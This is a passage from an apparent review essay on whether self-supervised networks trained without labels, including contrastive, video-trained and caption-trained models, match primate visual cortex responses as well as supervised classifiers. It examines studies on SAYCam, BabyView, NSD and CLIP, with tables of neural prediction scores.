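Contrastive training uses no labels, but people choose both the augmentations and the photographs. If those choices carry the same information as labels, the comparison with supervised networks is weaker evidence that labels are unnecessary than it appears.

Augmentations train the network to ignore certain differences between images. Changing the colours of a car pushes the network to give a red car and a blue one similar embeddings, which helps with ImageNet's categories but would hinder an animal that has to find ripe fruit. Researchers also tend to judge new methods by how well a classifier can read ImageNet labels from the features, as Zhuang, Zhai and Yamins did with Local Aggregation. Researchers are therefore more likely to keep methods and settings that suit those categories. The autoencoder and colourisation networks,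 which predicted IT responses poorly, were not trained to ignore a comparable list of changes.

Choosing the augmentations is a form of human guidance, but it provides far less information than the labels do. The same few settings apply to every photograph, and none of them indicates that two different photographs show the same kind of thing. The contrastive networks' modest accuracy supports this, because if the augmentations were a good substitute for labels, Konkle and Alvarez's networks should have come closer to the classifier's 58.8%.

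The choice of augmentations can also make a network less like the brain. IT neurons carry information about an object's position, size and pose as well as its identity, but ordinary contrastive training tends to make the network discard whatever the augmentations change. Yerxa and colleagues therefore modified the training so that a given alteration shifts the embeddings of different photographs in a similar way. The network can then represent the alteration separately from the object's identity. This improved the match to IT, which suggests that standard augmentations are partly unsuited to modelling the brain, even if they work well for recognition.

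A young animal's ordinary experience might also supply the augmentations. Konkle and Alvarez compare the crops to successive eye movements, which bring different parts of a scene to the centre of view. Moving the head changes an object's position and size on the retina, and changes in lighting alter its colours. The animal would need to tell that two views belong together, which it could infer from their closeness in time. The analogy is weaker for mirroring a picture or turning it grey.

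A separate problem is that most ImageNet photographs centre on one object, so two random crops are likely to show parts of the same thing. In a photograph of a cluttered kitchen, one crop might show a kettle and the other a chair, and contrastive training would teach the network to represent them similarly.

Konkle and Alvarez tested how much this matters by training contrastive networks on other collections: a different set of object photographs, 1.8 million pictures of places, 3.1 million pictures of faces, and mixtures of objects, places and faces. The average change in correlation with the brain data was less than 0.044. The network trained only on places did about as well as the one trained on ImageNet. The one trained only on faces explained responses to the rotated objects clearly less well in both parts of the occipito-temporal cortex, but it matched the ImageNet network on the inanimate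 objects in the anterior region. That match is weak evidence, because no network explained much of the variance there.

So the contrastive networks don't seem to depend on ImageNet's particular objects, or even on pictures centred on a single object. But people took and selected all the photographs in these collections, and the test used small sets of isolated objects. Video from cameras on children's heads avoids most of that selection, and Zhuang and colleagues' networks trained on it predicted the responses of macaque neurons nearly as well as networks trained on ImageNet.

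## Can networks that learn from video match or beat classifiers?

Head-camera video preserves the order of views, unlike a collection of separate photographs. When a child turns a cup in her hands, successive frames show the cup from gradually changing angles, and a network can use their closeness in time instead of artificial crops and colour changes.

Networks trained on such video predict the activity of macaque neurons almost as well as classifiers do. There is little evidence that they do better, partly because recent studies often compare video networks only with one another.

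### Three ways to learn from video

One approach extends contrastive training to video. It matches two frames from the same clip, instead of two altered copies of a photograph, and uses frames from other clips as negatives. The network learns features that change little over a few seconds, such as the shape of a cup, because they make the two frames easy to match. Video also includes changes that the usual augmentations leave out, such as the rotations that Konkle and Alvarez's networks lacked. But if the child looks from the cup to the window between the two frames, training pulls together the embeddings of two unrelated views.

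Another approach hides part of a video and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) does this with video from one child's head camera, hiding 90% of each clip. The usual loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixel values. To fill a gap in a moving scene, a network has to combine what an object looked like earlier with where it has moved since.

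A network can also predict features of the hidden part instead of its pixels, as Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 does. A slowly updated copy of the network turns the complete clip into feature vectors, one for each small region. The network receives the clip with some regions missing and predicts the copy's vectors for those regions.

Whether a network predicts pixels or features affects which mistakes produce the largest errors. Suppose the hidden patch is a row of four stripes with brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. A network that predicts the stripes shifted by one place is wrong by 0.8 at every stripe, so its mean squared error is 0.64. A network that predicts uniform grey, 0.5 everywhere, has an error of only 0.16. If the target is instead a single feature, the contrast between light and dark stripes regardless of their position, the true value is 0.8. The shifted stripes have the same contrast,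 so their error is zero, while the grey patch has no contrast and an error of 0.64.

IT neurons also tolerate shifts in position, which is a reason to prefer feature prediction for modelling IT. However, a copy of the network supplies the prediction targets, and the copy's features may not keep the information that IT keeps.

### Video from three children

The first test against neurons of networks trained on video from real children used SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Yamins estimates that the recordings total roughly a tenth of a year of a child's experience. The footage is hard to learn from. According to *The BabyView dataset* (2024), it has low resolution and a lot of motion blur, every frame carries a timestamp, and the narrow vertical field of view cuts off the children's hands and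 whatever they are holding.

The training method was video instance embedding, which Zhuang, She and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning From Video With Deep Neural Embeddings*, introduced for video in general. It takes several samples of frames from a clip, calculates an embedding for each sample, and combines them:

clip embedding = average of the sample embeddings / length of that average

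If two samples have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes about (0.89, 0.45) when rescaled to length 1. The rest of the method follows Local Aggregation, but uses clips instead of photographs. One of the network's two pathways is an ordinary ResNet-18 that processes single frames, and the other processes 16 consecutive frames with filters that span time as well as space.

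Zhuang and colleagues then tested the network on the same V1, V4 and IT recordings as their ImageNet networks. It predicted neural responses much better than PredNet, the next-frame predictor, trained on the same SAYCam footage. It also did better than a Local Aggregation network trained on single SAYCam frames. The second comparison is more informative because both networks group similar inputs and learned from the same children's footage. The gain therefore comes from learning from video rather than single frames, though some of it may be due to the extra pathway.

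The video network still predicted these neurons slightly worse than the networks trained on ImageNet, and the difference was statistically significant. Since a Local Aggregation network trained on ImageNet predicts these neurons about as well as a classifier does, the video network probably falls slightly short of the classifier too. Yamins's lecture slides describe the result in one place as matching or exceeding ImageNet training and in another as leaving some gap, and the second description fits the statistics better.

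Still, this is a strong result for a network trained on a tenth of a year of blurry footage. Its features were less useful for recognising objects, and Yamins describes the representations that networks learn from such footage as not very strong. He gives several reasons why a child's video is harder to learn from than ImageNet, including that it is in order instead of shuffled and shows far fewer distinct things, although from more viewpoints. In 2025 he thought there had been too little footage to tell whether the methods or the data caused the shortfall.

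SAYCam also leaves out the first six months of life, yet O'Doherty and colleagues found category structure in the ventral cortex of infants at two months. Zhuang and colleagues list other omissions, including the waves of spontaneous retinal activity before birth, the long period of blurred vision after birth, and the other senses. SAYCam is therefore only a rough stand-in for what an infant's visual system learns from.

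### The Zero-shot World Model

More footage is now available. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used 868 hours of video for training, or about three months of waking experience. The video came from BabyView, a newer head-camera collection with 34 children aged from about five months to five years.

Their network predicts pixels, but it hides them unevenly. Each training example is a pair of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, which the network divides into 1,024 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The input is the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches in the second. The output is a prediction of the whole second frame, and training minimises

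average of ‖*f*₂ − *f̂*₂‖²

where *f*₂ is the true second frame and *f̂*₂ the predicted one. Suppose a hand pushes a red cup to the right between the two frames. The first frame shows what the cup looks like, and a single visible patch with part of its rim shows how far it has moved. Together they are enough to redraw the cup in its new place. The few visible patches thus carry mostly information about motion, and the first frame carries the appearance. In the team's tests, revealing 10% of the second frame removed 90% of the prediction error on patches that stayed hidden.

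This arrangement lets researchers use the network for tasks it never trained on, hence "zero-shot" in its name. To find the outline of an object, they shift one patch on it and compare the new prediction with the original. The pixels that move with the patch belong to the object. Given two images taken from slightly different positions, the network picked the farther of two points with more than 90% accuracy. Results on most tasks were similar when it trained on only 132 hours of video from one child. Hiding the same share of both frames made the network substantially worse.

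For the neural tests, the team used NSD and TVSD and fitted a linear mapping from each layer. The scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling, for the best layer. "Child video" means BabyView, and the last column averages three human and two macaque areas above V1, V2 and V3:

| Network | Training video | Human V1 | Human high ventral | Macaque V4 | Macaque IT | Higher-area average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
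| World model, 170 million weights | Child video | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| World model, 1 billion | Child video | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| World model, 170 million | Standard set | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| World model, 1 billion | Standard set | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million | Child video | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| V-JEPA 2, 300 million | Standard set | 1.07 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

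This comparison includes neither a classifier nor an untrained network. The team tested a classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, on motion, depth and similar tasks but did not report neural scores for it. The scores show that a network trained on children's video can predict both datasets well, but not whether a classifier would have predicted them better.

Many of the human scores are above 1, which should be impossible. Apart from chance errors in the score, a value of 1.19 in the high ventral region means that the true ceiling must be roughly 19% higher than the estimate. Aw and colleagues attribute such values to noise in the estimated ceilings and advise caution. The ranking of the networks may still be right, since they all share the same ceilings, but a human score of 1 or more is weak evidence that a network has reached the true ceiling. The macaque scores stay below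 1 and are easier to interpret. In IT, the six networks score between 0.87 and 0.93.

Both datasets use still photographs, and the team also extracted the networks' features from static images. The test therefore did not directly measure the world model's ability to work out which parts of a scene move together. Aw and colleagues suggest extracting features while the network predicts what would happen if a patch moved, which would probably require recordings made with moving stimuli.

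### How much does children's video cost?

Aw and colleagues put more weight on another result, which is how much a network's neural score drops when it trains on video of what children see instead of its standard training set. In the higher areas, V-JEPA 2 lost 10.4% of its score on average, whereas the world model lost 2.1% with 170 million weights and 1.5% with 1 billion. The team concludes that the world model's objective is more robust to training on what a child sees.

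Most of V-JEPA 2's loss comes from the human data. It lost between 12.9% and 16.2% in the three higher human areas, where its original scores were furthest above the ceiling, but only 2.5% in macaque V4 and 5.8% in macaque IT, an average of about 4% for the two macaque areas. The smaller world model lost essentially nothing in those two areas, and the larger one lost 0.7%. The difference between the objectives is in the same direction in both species, but it appears much smaller in the macaque recordings.

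The switch to 868 hours of video also cut V-JEPA 2's training data more drastically, because its standard training set is much larger than the roughly 7,000 hours in the largest collection used for the world model. After the switch, the two kinds of network predict brain activity about equally well, with higher-area averages of 0.96 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.97 for the smaller world model. A fairer test of robustness would be to train both on the same large collection and then cut it by the same amount for each.

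The success of pixel prediction is surprising because autoencoders, which also reconstruct pixels, predicted only V1 well in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. The world model's middle layers match higher areas best, and the match declines towards its last layers, whereas V-JEPA 2 matches best in its late layers. Aw and colleagues tentatively suggest that the world model's last layers specialise in producing pixels. Predicting how things move may require more abstract features in the middle layers, even when the output is pixels. An ordinary autoencoder has less need for such features because its input already contains everything it has to reproduce.

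The team also tracked the scores during training. The match to early visual areas rose quickly and the match to higher areas rose more slowly, which resembles the order in which the visual system is thought to mature. This is weak evidence about development, though, because features that predict V1 are easy to learn with many different objectives. Early layers also matched early areas in every network compared, so that result isn't distinctive.

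### Predicting the next glimpse

People move their eyes several times a second, so even a motionless scene reaches the brain as a sequence of images. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues trained networks to predict what the next eye movement will reveal (*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, 2025). They used photographs of everyday scenes, not video. For each photograph, an existing model of human gaze generated a plausible series of points to look at, and the team cropped a small square, or glimpse, around each point.

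A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs with SimCLR, and then frozen, turned each glimpse into an embedding. A second network received these embeddings in sequence and learned to predict the next one. Its loss was contrastive, with other glimpses from the same scene and from different scenes as negatives. In one example, the input was a baseball player's upper body and the next eye movement went downwards. The prediction was closest to a glimpse of a sportsperson's feet on the ground.

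The team trained four versions of the network, with or without a memory of earlier glimpses and with or without information about the direction and size of the next eye movement. They tested each version with RSA on 515 NSD scenes that all participants had viewed and none of the networks had trained on. Each network's score was the share of variance in the brain's dissimilarities that the network's dissimilarities explained.

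In the higher part of the ventral stream, all four versions scored above the glimpse embeddings they received as input. The best version, which had memory but no eye-movement information, also beat two control networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict which classes of objects a scene contained and the other to predict a language model's embedding of the scene's caption. It also beat many ready-made networks, of which EfficientNet-B3 came closest. Those networks explained little or nothing beyond what the glimpse network explained.

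This is one of the few direct tests of a label-free sequential objective against labels, because it includes a control network trained on object classes. The control had the same architecture and training data, so the advantage over it can reasonably be attributed to the objective. The lead over ready-made networks is harder to interpret because those networks had not trained on the same kind of scene photographs. Thorat and colleagues also took the best score across all layers and all glimpse positions, which gave their own networks more chances to score well.

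Glimpse prediction also builds on features from earlier training. When those features come from a SimCLR-trained ResNet-50, they were learned without labels, but much of the finished network's information about objects still comes from ImageNet photographs. The gaze model is another source of human information. Glimpse prediction therefore seems to be a good way to turn object features into scene features, but whether it could also produce the object features remains to be shown.

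Adding memory to the networks raised the explained variance by 0.028 on average, but adding information about eye movements did not improve the match to the brain. It lowered the explained variance by 0.039 in networks without memory, and in networks with memory its effect depended on which fixed network supplied the embeddings. Yet the version with both was the best at predicting the next glimpse, and it could recall what had appeared at a given place in a scrambled scene. Doing better at the training task didn't bring a better match to cortex, much as higher ImageNet accuracy no longer does for classifiers. Eye-movement information may not have helped because people in the NSD experiment kept their eyes on a central point, so their brains had no eye movements to take into account.

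### Generating the next second

In *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex Than Observed Video*, Bang, Chung and Kim (2026) used fMRI data from the BOLD Moments Dataset, in which ten people each watched 1,102 three-second video clips. The researchers fitted encoding models on 1,000 of the clips and tested them on the other 102.

The networks were video diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from videos. To generate a clip, they start with pure noise and remove it in steps. The main model, Helios, can also continue an existing clip. The team gave it each three-second clip, had it generate one more second, and recorded its activations for that new second at all 40 layers and 50 steps.

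They compared these "future" features with two alternatives. One was the watched clip in the form that Helios's first layer receives. The other was features from the base model Helios was developed from, taken while that model removed noise from the watched clip itself. The scores are shares of explainable variance, so they look lower than the correlation ratios for NSD and TVSD.

The future features explained 0.334 of the explainable variance in the visual cortex as a whole, against 0.301 for the base model. In the primary visual cortex, both explained about 0.240. The future features had a much larger advantage over the input to Helios. Only the future features explained 0.222 of the variance, both sets explained another 0.111, and the input explained nothing that the future features didn't. In the ventral stream, the part that only the future features explained rose to 0.314.

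The comparison with the input is lopsided because the network's features have gone through many layers of processing that the input's have not. Almost any good network would outperform its own input in higher visual areas. The comparison with the base model is fairer, and the lead there is 0.033.

Even that lead doesn't show that the visual cortex represents the future. The future features matched the brain best at the first step, when the new second of video is still noise, so nearly all their information must come from the clip that the participants had watched. They may be as much a well-processed summary of that clip as a forecast. fMRI can't settle this because its one slow response per clip mixes perception with any prediction.

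The result is also weak evidence about the role of labels, because the main comparison is between two generators and includes no classifier. Both generators descend from Wan 2.1, a model that makes video from written descriptions and so learned from captions. Bang and colleagues left the text prompt empty during their tests, but captions had still contributed to the training.

### Motion and the dorsal stream

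Training on video might matter more for models of the dorsal stream than for models of the ventral stream. The dorsal stream runs from the early visual areas towards the top of the brain, and its neurons respond strongly to motion, which a classifier trained on photographs has no way to learn about.

Most models of these areas have used some form of supervision, though not object labels. *STSBench*, which presents a large set of recordings from the macaque dorsal stream, describes earlier work on the middle temporal area (MT), where many neurons respond most strongly to movement in a particular direction. An early model predicted MT responses to natural video with a bank of filters for moving edges. Mineault and colleagues later compared that model with two deep networks, one trained to recognise actions and the other to estimate the viewer's own movement. They concluded that the dorsal stream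 is optimised for estimating the viewer's own movement.

That network, called DorsalNet, was supervised with the true values of self-motion in simulated drone footage, although self-motion is not a human-given category and an animal has other cues to how it is moving. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing in the primate brain* reports that an unsupervised network, a relative of the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues used for face neurons, predicted the same neurons better. The two networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the result shows that the true values are unnecessary for a good score, but not that learning without them is better.

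*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* compares families of networks with human neural and behavioural recordings and concludes that the brain does not need separate objectives for recognising things and for motion. In its analysis, two abilities account for the visual hierarchy: recognising objects, and recognising motion regardless of what is moving. Both emerged in networks optimised to model how the world changes. The organisation it describes is gradual and spread across the cortex, without a sharp division into two streams.

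This is a more ambitious claim than a tie on IT scores. It keeps object recognition as part of the explanation of visual cortex but treats it as a by-product of a broader goal. This matters for the role of labels because object recognition need not be the objective, even if the cortex does it. Good predictions alone would not establish that world modelling is the objective, since networks with other goals may acquire the same two abilities.

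### Objective, data, size or motion?

A video network and an ImageNet classifier usually differ in many ways at once. The video network may be a larger transformer with more training data, and the test may use moving stimuli. The scores that Aw and colleagues report allow a rough separation of some of these factors:

| Change | Network | Higher-area average | Macaque IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel prediction instead of feature prediction | V-JEPA 2 to the smaller world model, both on child video | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.88 |
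| 1 billion weights instead of 170 million | World model on child video | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Standard training set instead of child video | World model, 170 million weights | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Standard training set instead of child video | World model, 1 billion weights | 1.01 → 1.03 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| Standard training set instead of child video | V-JEPA 2, 300 million weights | 0.96 → 1.07 | 0.87 → 0.93 |

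Changing the objective makes the least difference to the higher-area average, making the world model larger helps more, and training V-JEPA 2 on a larger and more varied dataset helps most. When V-JEPA 2 leads a ranking, its training data therefore explain the lead at least as well as its objective does. The comparison of objectives is imperfect because V-JEPA 2 has nearly twice as many weights as the smaller world model, which may hide part of an advantage for pixel prediction. The table also doesn't show whether feature prediction makes better use of large datasets, since the world model was never trained on one of that size.

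The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. The world model and V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, while the networks trained on SAYCam were convolutional. Their scores come from different recordings and different encoding models, so the higher scores in the newer work are not evidence of progress. The comparison still lacks a transformer of the same size trained on the same frames with labels. The glimpse study included such a control for its own small networks, and the label-free objective did better.

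Part of the brain's response to a video clip depends on motion, which a network that processes one frame at a time cannot detect. If a video network predicts these responses better than an ImageNet classifier, the advantage may come from its input rather than from learning without labels. A better comparison is with a classifier that also processes video, such as one trained to name the action in each clip.

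Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025) studied networks of this kind. According to Bang and colleagues' summary, modelling change over time improved the match to early visual areas, whereas training on a classification task improved the match to higher ones. This counts against the view that video makes labels unnecessary. It suggests that the two kinds of learning contribute differently, and that with moving stimuli, learning categories helps predict the same areas that classifiers first became known for predicting. It doesn't show that human labels are necessary, because a video network might acquire similar categories by learning which things behave alike. The SAYCam result makes that plausible for macaque IT and still pictures. To test it for moving pictures and the human brain, researchers could compare a video classifier with a label-free network that has the same architecture and is trained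 on the same clips.

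## Where do labels or captions still help?

Training on labels has a clearer benefit for matching the mistakes people make than for predicting neural responses to pictures. Networks trained on captions predict responses in some high-level areas of the human brain especially well, but their advantage over label-free networks shrinks when both learn from the same pictures.

### A few labels make a network's mistakes more human

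The Local Aggregation network that Zhuang and colleagues tested in 2019 predicted V4 and IT neurons at least as well as a classifier did, but its mistakes in naming objects were less like people's than the classifier's were. The team therefore trained it further with labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 photographs. A baby given that many labels over its first year would get one every seven minutes while awake, compared with one every 13 seconds for the full set.

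The other photographs stayed in the training set without labels, and the team compared two ways of learning from the mixture. Mean Teacher trains the network to classify the labelled photographs correctly and to match the outputs of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's. Local Label Propagation infers each missing label from a weighted vote among labelled photographs with similar embeddings, in which closer neighbours count for more. If two neighbours labelled "strawberry" have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and one labelled "tomato" has 0.2, the inferred label is "strawberry", and the network trains on it.

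The team scored the results with the behavioural part of Brain-Score. Local Label Propagation matched human mistakes significantly better than Mean Teacher and all the networks trained without labels. The paper gives the scores only as a bar chart, with axis marks at 0.15 and 0.20, so the gains are probably a few hundredths at most. But repeated training runs typically differed by only 0.001, so differences between runs can't explain the gains. The best classifiers, trained with all the labels, still did significantly better. In their later, fuller paper, Zhuang and colleagues again found that a small number of labels substantially improved the match to human mistakes.

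It is less clear that the labels themselves made the difference. Local Label Propagation is also much better than Mean Teacher at recognising objects, and among the classifiers that Schrimpf and colleagues tested, more accurate networks generally made more human-like mistakes. A newer label-free network that recognises objects better might therefore close some of the gap.

### Why neurons and mistakes can disagree

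Researchers fit the encoding model to the neural recordings themselves, but they fit the classifier behind the behavioural score to the correct answers, so the behavioural test involves no fitting to people's mistakes.

Suppose two networks both represent an object's shape and colour, but shape varies more strongly in the first network's activations and colour in the second's. An encoding model can give a weak feature a large weight, so it can predict a neuron that responds to shape from either network. A classifier trained on the activations for a limited number of pictures tends to rely on the stronger features, so with the second network it may confuse a brown dog with a brown bear where people would not. Training a network on labels strengthens the features that separate the labelled categories, which could make its mistakes more human-like without adding anything that an encoding model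 couldn't already use.

Human mistakes also depend on more than the ventral stream. People in the behavioural test chose between familiar objects whose names they had used for years, and some of their errors may arise in memory or decision-making. A network may therefore need labels to match human choices even if the ventral stream developed without them.

Judgements of similarity show a comparable pattern. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, compared three networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture: MoCo, which learned without labels; a classifier, which learned from labels; and CLIP, which learned from captions. On average across three sets of objects, CLIP came closest to people's judgements of which objects go together, followed by the classifier and then MoCo. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect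 of labels, because CLIP had trained on far more pictures, and for two of the three sets people rated similarity in meaning, which favours networks that learned from words.

### Faces, animals and objects

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte doubted unsupervised models in 2014 mainly because of the division between animate and inanimate things. The title of a 2021 study, *Unsupervised object learning explains face but not animate category structure*, suggests that the problem remains. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet twice, once with labels and once with contrastive learning. At many points during 200 passes through the training set, they measured how the deepest convolutional layer represented 96 object pictures and how strongly faces, animate things and inanimate things each clustered. They compared these clusters with adults' fMRI responses.

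The contrastive network explained the human data better than the classifier at 80% of these points, partly because it grouped faces together. Neither network reproduced the brain's clusters of animate and inanimate things at any point in training, so the study is not evidence that labels help. The researchers suggest that these clusters are hard to learn from still images alone.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, seems to suggest the opposite. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, a label-free method that makes each output number agree across two views of a photograph while keeping different outputs uncorrelated. Then, following a procedure that brain researchers use to find category-selective regions, they showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects,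 along with scrambled pictures, and looked for units that responded significantly more to one category than to each of the others.

In one late layer of the trained network, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. Only the trained network's units stayed selective for the same categories on a second, quite different set of pictures. The units also mattered for recognition. Setting all the face-selective units to zero lowered the accuracy of a classifier using the network's output by 53 percentage points on the ten worst-affected ImageNet categories, many of which were dog breeds. Silencing the scene-selective units barely affected accuracy on those ten.

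For the comparison with the brain, Prince and colleagues used NSD and an unusually strict encoding model. Only face-selective units could predict face-selective regions, only scene-selective units could predict scene-selective regions, and so on. All weights had to be positive, and a penalty kept most of them close to zero. Without these limits, scene units could predict a face region simply by receiving negative weights. The average correlations for four of the 11 regions, on 515 new pictures, were:

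| Region | Responds most to | Predicted responses | Predicted dissimilarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area (FFA-1) | Faces | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | Scenes | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Bodies | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Visual word form area (VWFA-1) | Written words | 0.28 | 0.41 |

An AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels also developed selective units, and the main brain results held for it too. More specialised labels gave worse results. A network trained to recognise 3,372 people from their faces reached only 0.32 for responses in FFA-1, although the test may have put it at a disadvantage, because NSD uses images of everyday scenes rather than a large set of individual faces.

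### Do the two results conflict?

A network can have units that prefer faces or animals even if the layer as a whole doesn't separate animate from inanimate pictures. The 2021 study looked at the clusters in a whole layer, whereas Prince and colleagues used only the selective units. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) found that only 3.6% of the units in the final stage of eight label-free ResNet-50s were face-selective. In a layer of 1,000 units, those 36 would have little effect on the overall dissimilarity between two pictures, but they could be enough to predict a face region.

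Janini and Cichy also looked for the animacy preference directly. They scanned 32 people as they viewed 40 kinds of picture, including animals, large and small objects, rooms and cartoon faces. The face-selective units in the networks responded more to animals than to objects, as the fusiform face area does, and the scene-selective units preferred large objects, as the parahippocampal place area does. Across all 40 kinds, the networks' average responses correlated with those of the brain at 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes. When pictures of the preferred category were excluded, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83.

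Part of the animate/inanimate division can emerge without labels, but other features of the brain's face region, the fusiform face area, did not emerge reliably. This region responded more to cartoon faces and to isolated eyes than to objects. Only one of the eight networks showed this preference for cartoon faces, and four showed it for eyes. The study did not include a classifier, so it is unclear whether training with labels would have produced these preferences more reliably.

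ImageNet's labels may be the wrong ones for teaching animacy. They separate two breeds of dog as much as they separate a dog from a teapot, and no label groups dogs with crabs. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte raised AlexNet's score to the noise ceiling after adding classifiers trained on broader labels, including "animate or inanimate". These broader labels helped, though motion in video might serve the same purpose.

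### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining) has two parts, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for text. It is also trained contrastively, but each positive pair is a picture and its own caption, and the negatives are mismatched pictures and captions. For a photograph captioned "a girl throws a ball to her dog", training moves the embeddings of the photograph and its caption closer together, and moves the photograph's embedding away from that of, say, "a red kettle on a stove".

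CLIP learns from captions, almost all of them different, instead of a fixed list of categories, so it is not a classifier in the usual sense. It still depends on human labels, because people wrote the captions, which often name several categories and describe how the named things are related. Two photographs of dogs that look nothing alike can end up close together in CLIP because both captions contain the word "dog". Ordinary contrastive learning has no such link between separate photographs. CLIP's success therefore can't show that explaining visual cortex activity requires a classifier, or that it can be done without human labels.

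Wang (2021), in *Image embeddings informed by natural language*, reported early evidence that training on captions helps. Encoding models based on CLIP predicted NSD responses in higher visual areas with correlations of up to 0.86, and did better there than models based on ResNet, AlexNet or the language model BERT. CLIP also explained some variance that networks trained only on images or only on text did not. The advantage did not come from using a transformer instead of a convolutional network.

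CLIP might predict brain activity better in these comparisons because it trained on more images, whether or not the captions help. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* points out that CLIP's training set had 400 million image-text pairs, compared with just over a million images for ImageNet networks.

### Captions or more pictures?

Training networks on the same pictures with and without captions can separate the effect of the captions from that of the pictures. Wang and colleagues did this in the full version of their study, published in 2023, using YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, the CLIP-style network lost some of its ability to match the brain. Its remaining advantage over a label-free network was mainly in regions selective for bodies and faces, perhaps because captions describe what people are doing with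 each other.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on four other fMRI datasets. They used RSA and asked whether CLIP could explain any of the brain's dissimilarities that the competing networks could not. They first used the original CLIP against the classifier and MoCo, then a smaller-scale CLIP against SimCLR, both trained on YFCC15M:

| Pictures and participants | Does the original CLIP add anything? | Does CLIP add anything with matched pictures? |
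|---|---|---|
| 95 objects, 26 hearing people | Yes | No |
| 95 objects, 32 deaf signers | Yes | No |
| 14 fruits and vegetables, 33 hearing people | Yes | Yes, in one small region |
| 720 kinds of object, 3 hearing people | Yes | Yes, in all three people |

The matched comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because learning from captions seems to need a lot of data. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 40.4% when trained on the smaller collection, compared with 76.2% for the original. Training a label-free network on hundreds of millions of pictures instead would be fairer to CLIP. Still, the results suggest that much of the original CLIP's advantage came from its training pictures.

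In three of the same four datasets, all but the fruits and vegetables, the ImageNet classifier explained dissimilarities that MoCo did not. This is modest evidence in favour of labels. It doesn't show that the classifier matches the brain better overall, since MoCo may explain dissimilarities that the classifier misses.

Captions have a clearer benefit for predicting some kinds of behaviour. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* compares nine networks, all trained on YFCC15M, combining three transformer sizes with three objectives: SimCLR, caption learning, and both together. The networks that learned from captions predicted people's emotional responses to pictures better than those trained with SimCLR alone. The captions are the likely cause, because the training pictures and architectures were the same across objectives.

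### Does language shape visual cortex?

If CLIP matches the brain because language shapes human vision, damage to the connections between language regions and visual cortex should weaken the match. Chen and colleagues tested this in 33 stroke patients. Each patient saw greyscale pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether the real thing is typically red. The researchers also measured the condition of the nerve fibres between visual cortex and six language regions. In patients whose fibres to the left angular gyrus were in worse condition, visual cortex matched CLIP less well and MoCo better. Fibres to the right angular gyrus, which is less specialised for language, showed no such relationship.

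This test is ingenious because it varies the brain instead of the network. But the link was significant for only one of the six language regions, and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing all six. The task also required people to know colours that the pictures didn't show, which may draw on language more than ordinary looking does. If the effect is real, it could reflect signals that language areas send while a person looks at a picture, or a reorganisation of visual cortex after the stroke. Neither would mean that the ventral stream needs language to develop its features.

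Monkeys offer a simpler check, since they have no language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, showed the same 1,000 NSD pictures to macaques and compared the results with those from four people. They tested label-free vision networks, networks such as CLIP that learned from pictures and text, and language models that received only the captions. The average encoding scores were:

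| Type of model | Human occipito-temporal cortex | Macaque IT |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only, label-free | 0.365 | 0.441 |
| Vision with captions | 0.365 | 0.415 |
| Language only | 0.332 | 0.338 |

Captions gave vision networks no advantage in either species. Language models predicted macaque IT surprisingly well even though they were given no images. Language can't have shaped the monkeys' vision, and Conwell and colleagues conclude that the models did well because text reflects the structure of the visual world. They also partitioned the variance in the human data that the best vision model, the best language model and macaque IT could explain. Macaque IT shared 67% of it with at least one of the models. The vision model alone accounted for 18.4% and the language model alone for 14.6%, so the variance specific to humans was not explained mainly by the language model.

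Language could still play a smaller role in people. The language models did slightly better in some regions towards the front and side of the brain, especially the extrastriate body area, where Wang and colleagues also found a remaining advantage for captions.

Captions may help largely because they list the things in a picture, as object labels do. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (McMahon, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers altered the captions given to language models and found that the match to the ventral stream depended strongly on the nouns. If this is why captions help, a network that learns to recognise the same objects from images could reach the same score.

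### New information or a quicker route?

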